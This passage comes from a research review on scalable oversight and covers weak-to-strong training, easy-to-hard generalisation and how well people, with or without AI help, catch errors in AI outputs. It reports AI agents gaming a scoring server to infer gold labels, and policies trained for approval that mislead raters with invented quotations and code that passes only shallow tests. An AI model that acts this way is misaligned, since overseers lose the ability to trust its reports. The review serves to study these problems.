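If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and a copy of the student trained on gold labels 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

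The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
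| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each labelling data for the next larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply raters prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the replies without any labels, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

No remedy worked in every case. The confidence reward made smaller students slightly worse, and the chain of models did not help on the ChatGPT task. That task had the worst results and is also the most relevant, since a model that predicts raters' preferences is a reward model. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy against it, so they couldn't see whether a policy would exploit it as policies have exploited model judges.

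Another remedy is to give a weak label more weight when the weak model is confident. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and students with 7 and 14 billion. A separate preference model rated the students above their untrained versions 56.6% of the time after training on weighted labels, 55.8% on unweighted labels and 53.9% on human labels. These differences are small, and the ratings came from a model rather than people.

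### AI agents look for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, in an experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to decide which of two chat replies people had preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude copies then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached 0.97 after five days (800 hours of combined work) at a cost of about $18,000.

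One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates which weak labels are wrong. It prompts the untrained student for its preference in several wordings and with the replies in both orders. It then estimates how far to trust each label based on the teacher's confidence, how consistent the student's preferences are, and whether teacher and student agree. It trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the correction with the improved student.

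Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for two of the methods on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human result for code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relied on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker for code. They also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, by asking only for a one-word choice between A and B.

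The agents could submit predictions any number of times to a server that scored them against gold labels. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some changed a single prediction and used the change in score to work out the correct label. On maths, one ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each problem. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but even agents that didn't hack the scoring used the gold labels to choose among many methods. An overseer of a more capable policy wouldn't have those labels. The maths and code results are therefore better evidence than the 0.97 result, although the researchers still tuned some settings on those tasks.

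### Labels for easy cases only

Developers can avoid many wrong labels by asking people to label only cases they can judge. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* is success on hard problems after training on easy ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on school and college science, trivia and grade-school maths. They sorted questions mostly by human standards, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Their measure resembles PGR but starts from the strong model's accuracy with no labels at all, instead of the weak teacher's:

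$$\frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{no labels}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{no labels}}$$

PGR depends on the choice of starting point. In the earlier example with a PGR of 0.6, suppose the strong model already scores 70% when simply asked the questions. The weak labels then raised its score from 70% to 72%, when it could have reached 80%, so the PGR falls to 0.2.

On hard questions, easy training data usually scored between 0.7 and 1 by this stricter measure. The data was often only eight or ten examples in the model's prompt. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, since so few could hardly teach it college science. The score fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. For college questions, it was 0.74 with eighth-grade examples and 0.57 with third-grade examples.

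These scores compare training on easy labels with training on correct hard labels, which an overseer may be unable to provide. Hase and colleagues therefore also compared easy labels with hard labels that contained more errors. They assumed labellers make twice as many mistakes on college questions as on high-school questions, and tested the models on college questions. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy labels gave better results. Such error rates are realistic, because experts get at least 28% of difficult graduate-level science questions wrong.

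Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models had answered them, then divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty. They trained seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank at more distant levels, where some models did worse than with no training. Part of this loss may come from the training itself, since the smallest benchmark had only about 76 questions per level and the models had already learned to follow instructions.

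The two papers also define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions that are hard for models are often not the ones that are hard for people. For oversight, the relevant boundary is between questions people can label and questions they can't, and human measures of difficulty follow it more closely than model-based ones. Many questions beyond that boundary may be easy for a strong model, and training on easy labels could work well for those. Kordi and colleagues' results give reason for caution about problems that are also hard for the model.

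Other recent experiments found limits to training on easy data. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on hard problems beat those trained on easy ones at every level of difficulty. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that on-policy distillation on only very easy or only very hard questions generally did worse than on a mixture. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems helped with larger ones under every method except plain fine-tuning, but when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative. The hard problems in these experiments had reliable answers, so the results don't show that training on badly labelled hard problems is better than training on well-labelled easy ones.

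### Learning to predict the overseer

The main objection to both approaches is that the model may learn what the overseer would say instead of what is true. If an overseer mislabels 20% of examples in a predictable way, a model that always gives the true answer matches only 80% of the labels. A model that predicts the overseer can match all of them, so training favours it. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. They saw signs of this on the ChatGPT task. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

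Correct labels on easy cases remove this incentive but don't determine which rule the model learns. If the overseer is always right on easy cases, a model that answers truthfully and one that predicts the overseer's answer both match every label. They differ only on hard cases, where there are no labels to distinguish them.

One reply is that the true answer may be simpler for a strong model to learn than its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller ones, and that the confidence reward reduced copying further. But they warn that this may not carry over to human overseers, because their students had little practice at predicting small language models, while a model pretrained on human writing has a great deal of practice at predicting people.

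They also acknowledge that pretraining probably included people's correct answers to similar questions. Knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to draw out. As a partial answer, they had AlexNet, an early image classifier, label pictures for a stronger model pretrained without labels, and the student still did much better than its teacher. However, people had chosen the categories and could recognise them.

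Another reply is to look for signs of truth that don't require gold labels, such as consistency among a model's answers. Such methods can help when people are unreliable. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which people labelled only 53.8% of the training examples correctly, and a model prompted with those labels performed below its ability. But the paper also describes a deliberately impossible case, in which the user prefers poems that mention the sun. Searching the model's idea of a good poem wouldn't reveal that preference, so some labels are needed to specify what people want.

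*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free and easy-to-hard methods on data made to resemble real oversight more closely. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all methods gave answers that tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on maths. Combining methods helped only partly.

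The test was demanding for easy-to-hard training because the easy examples only compared the sizes of numbers. Even so, this training did best at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when nearly all the available examples were safe, with an AUC of 0.87 for a model with 70 billion parameters. The AUC was 0.67 for a model with 8 billion. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. They worry more broadly that on tasks without gold labels, a method could fail in these ways without anyone noticing.

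### Modelling what the overseer believes

If the overseer's mistakes are predictable, developers could try to correct for them. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting feedback as a judgement of what the overseer believes happened. For example, if a robot hand hovers in front of an object and a rater approves because it seems to be grasping the object, developers should treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, not hovering.

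In their model, an output $x$ has a list of features $\lambda(x)$, and the overseer believes it has the features $\epsilon(x)$. The list $R$ contains the weight the overseer gives each feature. The feedback is $\epsilon(x)\cdot R$, while the output's true value to the overseer is $\lambda(x)\cdot R$. The table adapts their example of a reviewer who scores code.

| Program | Actual features | Features the reviewer believes it has | Score |
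|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, has a security hole | Works | 1 |
| B | Works, has a security hole | Works, has a security hole | −4 |

The two programs have the same features, so their scores contradict each other if taken at face value. If we account for the reviewer's beliefs, program A's score implies that working code is worth 1, and program B's score then implies that a security hole is worth −5. Program A's true value is therefore −4, even though the reviewer approved of it.

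Without program B, the feedback would fit any value for a security hole, even a positive one, so training could reward security holes. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of the changes to $R$ that would alter the true value of some possible output but none of the overseer's scores. It disappears if the features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum of feature lists that the overseer has believed in. The overseer can therefore misjudge many outputs, but generally has to recognise each kind of flaw at least once. If a policy produces a new kind of flaw that no reviewer notices, the feedback contains no information about how bad it is, unless developers already know something about the reviewer's values.

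The developers must also know what the reviewer believed. In the example, they must know that program A has a security hole and that the reviewer missed it. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable model's internal representations for the actual features. For the beliefs, they suggest using the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. Developers would fit the weights to the feedback using the simulated beliefs, then apply those weights to the actual features. The model's features can differ from the overseer's concepts, as long as a linear formula can translate the features into those concepts and into the overseer's beliefs about them.

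Lang and Forré present this as a theoretical proposal and consider the simulation of beliefs its most speculative part, since a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal representations. If the simulation were wrong and the simulated reviewer noticed the security hole in program A that the real one had missed, the score of 1 would suggest that the reviewer doesn't mind security holes.

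## How accurately unaided people judge difficult AI outputs

To correct for an overseer's mistakes, as Lang and Forré propose, developers need to know which flaws people miss. People also miss flaws in each other's work, so any measurement of how well they judge AI outputs needs a baseline of how often they miss flaws in human work.

### Errors in work written by people

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of medical trials. They sent the reports to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, who knew that the reports were part of a study. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the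 second and 3.0 in the third (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*).

Their verdicts were better than these counts suggest. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation for all three papers, and about three quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended it for the second and third. One fatal error is enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds one has little reason to look for the other eight. But an AI output may contain only one serious error, and judging it correctly then depends on finding that error. Reviewers of the first paper had an average 29% chance of finding any given serious error, though this might have been higher if every reviewer had kept looking.

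The chance of finding an error also varied from error to error. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, while errors about the context of the study were easier to miss. This variation limits the benefit of adding reviewers, because they tend to find the same errors. Three reviewers who each had an independent 29% chance of finding each error would together find 64% of the errors on average. If the chance still averaged 29% but varied between errors, they would find fewer.

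Training helped a little. Reviewers who attended a workshop or used a self-study package found about three major errors in the next paper, compared with 2.1 for the others, but six months later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's medical review *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) rates the evidence that training improves error detection as low-certainty. That evidence comes from a single trial, apparently this one.

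In an earlier trial at the same journal, 221 reviewers commented on an average of two of eight planted weaknesses. The group that didn't know about the study did no better than the rest, which suggests that reviewers didn't miss weaknesses because they tried less hard on a paper they knew was a test.

Readers miss some errors that anyone with a calculator could find. An NHS summary of research on peer review cites a test in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Some of these discrepancies were impossible percentages. In a group of 200 patients, for example, each patient makes up 0.5%, so no result can be 12.3%.

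### Questions outside the reader's field

Other errors do require special knowledge to spot. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field chose the intended answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

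More time and access to information therefore did little to make up for missing expertise. The writers earned bonuses for questions that experts could answer and non-experts couldn't, so the result is not typical of science questions in general. The participants also had to find the answer themselves. Reading a worked solution could make an overseer's judgment easier, but a wrong solution can also mislead.

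### Raters before and after training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether training a policy for approval makes its errors harder for people to catch. On two tasks, people judged outputs the policy produced before and after this training.

- In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The gold labels came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit.
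- In APPS, a set of programming problems, the policy wrote a program. It counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, of which there were 34 per problem on average.

The policies were small, with 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. This reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

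The raters were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each QuALITY answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

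| Task and reward | False-positive rate, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 |

The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for QuALITY and 18.3 for APPS (given as percentages in the paper's summary). In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases.

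The policy's accuracy barely changed. With the general reward model, it went from about 52% before training to 50% after, no better than guessing between two answers. On APPS, it started at about 35%.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that rate can't come from the policy having learned the easy questions and left only hard ones. The raters also put at least as much effort into judging the trained policy's outputs. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY for both the original and the trained policy, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters got worse individually, depending on the task and reward.

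As a control, the researchers also trained policies on the gold labels. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning alone, made the errors more convincing.

### What the misleading outputs looked like

Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and some cited invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, the arguments kept to one answer and the invented evidence was relevant. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, and the wrong answer was that publishers would receive more money. The trained policy supported this answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater agreed, citing the statistics.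 In other arguments, the policy quoted real sentences from the passage selectively, so looking up the quotation did not expose the error.

The trained policy's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote, usually three to five, while the untrained policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. A program that passed the rater's tests could still be further from correct. In one case the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained policy's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained policy's program failed the rater's tests. The trained policy also split its programs into fewer functions and used more complicated control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, which training had taught the policy to pass. Raters also tended to look for code that would crash in unusual cases, and the trained policy wrote less of it.

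### Criticism of the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that, during training on QuALITY, the policy saw each passage cut to a few hundred tokens and the reward models saw none of it. According to GPT-4o, the shortened passage was insufficient to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. If the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the policy can gain reward only by sounding convincing.

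They then repeated the training with the general reward model and supplied the full passages, which required a newer policy model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their replication of the original experiment, it had fallen as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

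Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the limits as deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either. They have a point, since a 5,000-token passage is about 3,750 words and takes around 15 minutes to read, and raters had three minutes. But the 2024 paper describes its training as standard practice and doesn't mention the cuts. A developer training a policy to answer questions about a text would normally give it the full text.

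The critics did not repeat the test with human raters. Their policy became more accurate, but its remaining errors may still have become more convincing, since the first section's comparison of 15 models found that errors from stronger models were harder to catch. The QuALITY results are therefore good evidence that a policy rewarded by a judge that can't check its claims learns to mislead people as well as the judge, even people who can consult the source. They don't reliably show how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

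The programming result is somewhat more reliable, because only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. But a limit of 384 tokens on the policy's programs may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. Only ten people judged the programs, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$). The reward was an automatic check designed to resemble the raters' habits, so the experiment shows what happens when training targets a known weakness in how people check. A reward model trained on real human verdicts might not have learned that weakness so precisely.

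Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary their raters' skill, and they didn't vary the time limits either. More time would probably help a lot on QuALITY, where unhurried readers supplied the gold labels, but the *GPQA* results suggest that it would help much less when raters lack the necessary knowledge. In practice, overseers may not have more time. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran groups of AI agents on research problems for a few weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the results would take them months.

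*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its replies the top rating, and misleading language became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. The experiment did not measure how often evaluators mistook wrong answers for right ones, so it doesn't replicate the rise in the false-positive rate.

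### Overseeing a coding agent

People increasingly judge finished work by AI agents instead of single answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first program for each task. Two programs were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a *silent defect*, which the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

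Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In the other 43 cases they handed over a faulty program, a false-positive rate of 61%. The table shows the results by task. Confidence is the average rating, out of 5, that participants gave their finished program.

| Task | Silent defect | Corrected | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room conflicts | Merges classes that are back to back | 8% | 4.08 |
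| Attendance | Lists a person who attends several classes in only one of them | 25% | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 50% | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 75% | 4.50 |

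Participants did some checking of their own in nearly all of the 71 cases, and relied on the supplied checks alone in only 6. But a test reveals a defect only if the correct and faulty programs give different results on it. In the billing task, both programs give the right total for an ordinary charge and for a cancelled charge. Only a test that includes a refund exposes the defect, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, which should total zero.

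Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking failed. In 23 cases participants ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they investigated a specific risk, and 35 of these investigations produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and corrected it in 26. They corrected two other defects by different means. The most common failure was therefore not thinking of the right test, but in five cases participants had the evidence on screen and misread it.

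Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they left a silent defect in place. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had corrected the defect than when they had not, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first half of the session and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second. Before the second half they saw how their first three programs had done, but this did not make their confidence a better guide to whether they had corrected the defect. They probably based their confidence on signs such as plausible code and passed checks, which a silent defect leaves unchanged. One participant explained that when the tests and the supplied checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

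Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time went into the correction itself. They also rated their own thoroughness higher when they succeeded (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.49). This rating was useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. Developers might therefore learn more from asking raters how carefully they checked a particular output than how sure they are.

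More skilled programmers also corrected more of the silent defects. Beginners corrected 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative.

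The tasks were short, and several participants put in less effort because little was at stake. But some professionals take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

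### Which causes the experiments separate

The first section gave three reasons judgement may get worse: unfamiliar errors, outputs the overseer can't verify, and selection for approval. The experiments change different things, so they don't all provide evidence about the same cause.

| Experiment | What it compares | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* trials | Trained and untrained reviewers of the same flawed papers | How many errors people miss without any AI involvement |
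| *GPQA* | Experts and non-experts on the same questions | Inability to verify, due to missing knowledge |
| Wen and colleagues | Wrong outputs on the same questions, before and after training | Selection for approval |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Correct programs, silent defects and visible failures | Failure to run a check that was within reach |

The last row describes a problem separate from the three causes. Every silent defect was visible in a short program, and many participants had the skill to find it, but nothing prompted them to look in the right place. The readers who overlooked impossible percentages failed in the same way. A false-positive rate measured on people therefore includes defects they could have found but didn't check for, as well as defects they weren't able to find. Better incentives or prompts could help people catch more of the defects they are able to find,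 even if the policy is more capable than they are.

Selection is the most directly tested cause, because Wen and colleagues kept the questions, time limits and pool of raters the same. Even in that test, unfamiliarity may explain part of the rise. The raters received no feedback on the trained policy's errors. With feedback, they might have learned to distrust smooth statistics or to write harder tests.

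None of these experiments isolated the effect of unfamiliarity. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants corrected 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They checked about as often in the second half but targeted their checks better. They may have learned what this agent's errors looked like, or only that the tasks contained traps. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing one group of raters examples of a policy's past errors, only warning another group that errors are common, and testing both on new outputs.

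The policies in these experiments were also no more capable than the people judging them. One of Wen and colleagues' policies was guessing between two answers, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted the coding agent's defects themselves. Only *GPQA* has a real gap in ability, and that gap is between two groups of people. The high false-positive rates come from errors that people could have found with more time or a better-chosen test. Errors that only a more capable policy would make could be harder to find.

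## Whether AI assistance improves human judgement

An AI assistant could help people catch errors they miss on their own by suggesting a test, looking up facts or pointing to a faulty step. But it could also mislead them, and people who know it is usually right may stop checking.

### Keeping the experts out until the end

Testing whether assistance improves judgement requires overseers who can't verify the outputs alone, and gold labels that they can't see. *Sandwiching*, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, provides both. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less reliable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model by any method that doesn't use the experts' knowledge or writing. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts mark the results. The non-experts stand in for future overseers, except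 that the experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other had a limit of five minutes to answer QuALITY questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

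| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People with the model beat both the model and their own unaided performance, but fell short of the experts. Each human result comes from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who scored so well alone (84% and 89%) that the model could barely help them. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not, but their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy. On MMLU, confidence went from 54% to 80%, and the group's most confident answers were right only 81% of the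 time.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Participants credited their success to careful questioning, such as asking about each option separately and resetting the chat in between so that the model couldn't stick to an earlier answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation for MMLU: people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't (3.6 and 5.8 in a replication). The opposite pattern would be more likely if long cross-examination had produced the gains. This evidence is indirect, because hard questions probably led to longer conversations whatever people's strategy was. The pattern also didn't appear on QuALITY.

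A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives the observed 57%. Bowman and colleagues' model was also right 57% of the time when asked the questions directly. If it is equally accurate on the 57% of questions the person doesn't know, the two together score $0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57$, or about 75%, which is what the participants scored.

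If the model's accuracy is $m$, the person adds $0.43(1-m)$ to it. That is 18 percentage points here, but only 2 for a model that is right 95% of the time. The person adds even less if the model's errors are mostly on questions that the person can't answer. This person never evaluates an argument, so the strategy gives no protection on questions where the model knows more than the person.

### Deference as the baseline

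For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They recruited 192 people online, and each answered one two-option question from each subject. Participants estimated the probability that each option was correct, chatted with an OpenAI model, and then revised their estimates. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat.

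Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterwards, but simply accepting the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. People could therefore have given more accurate answers by deferring to the model, which takes no skill or time. Deference also becomes harder to beat as models improve.

An overseer who always defers has a false-positive rate of 100% and gives a policy no useful training signal. The participants did slightly better, reaching the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. Combined with the overall accuracy, this means they sided with about 82% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. Even these figures overstate how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave arguments for the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions, pieced the answer together from several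 replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistent in its errors or deceives competently.

Reading arguments for both options didn't significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% without them). It helped when the model was wrong, perhaps because participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general. This benefit was found in an exploratory analysis, not a planned test, so it needs replication.

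### Research that supports a wrong answer

Two biases could explain why people defer too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports one's existing beliefs.

Participants in the first experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not check the model's claims. In the second, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers more time and internet access. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's written answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

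The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Its quality was part of the problem, since experts considered only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. This happened even in a later wave that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. For example, a wrong legal argument may cite five real rules but misapply one, and looking up the rules would make the argument seem more reliable.

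Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but the results are consistent with GPT-4's answers drawing both weak and strong researchers towards its own score of 75%. Overseers might partly avoid this effect by forming a view before they see the AI's answer, much as the model judges in an earlier section made fewer errors when they had to write down their own answer first.

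The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), cautions that these results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general, because the researchers tested only simple methods.

### Critiques written by a model

A model's critique gives the overseer something specific to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's data labellers to find flaws in summaries, some of which contained a flaw planted by their human writer. The labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques from a model. The flaws they reported with assistance were valid only slightly less often, at 71% compared with 73% without it, as judged by the summaries' writers.

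Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to fault. That is encouraging for an overseer who depends on the policy's own abilities. But the models could sometimes detect that an answer was poor without producing a critique explaining why, and this gap didn't clearly narrow as they got larger.

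In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger critic on computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then used the altered programs to train a model called CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

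Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's because the reviewers deleted some of its false alarms, but they still contained more than reviews by people working alone.

The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a flaw, people who reviewed the answer with its critique found a substantial problem 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this difference is probably because the critic had picked out the more suspicious answers.

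McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better policies, but they did not train a policy on the improved reviews. They acknowledge that a critic could also introduce consistent new biases into the labels, which a policy might learn to exploit.

### Debates with human judges

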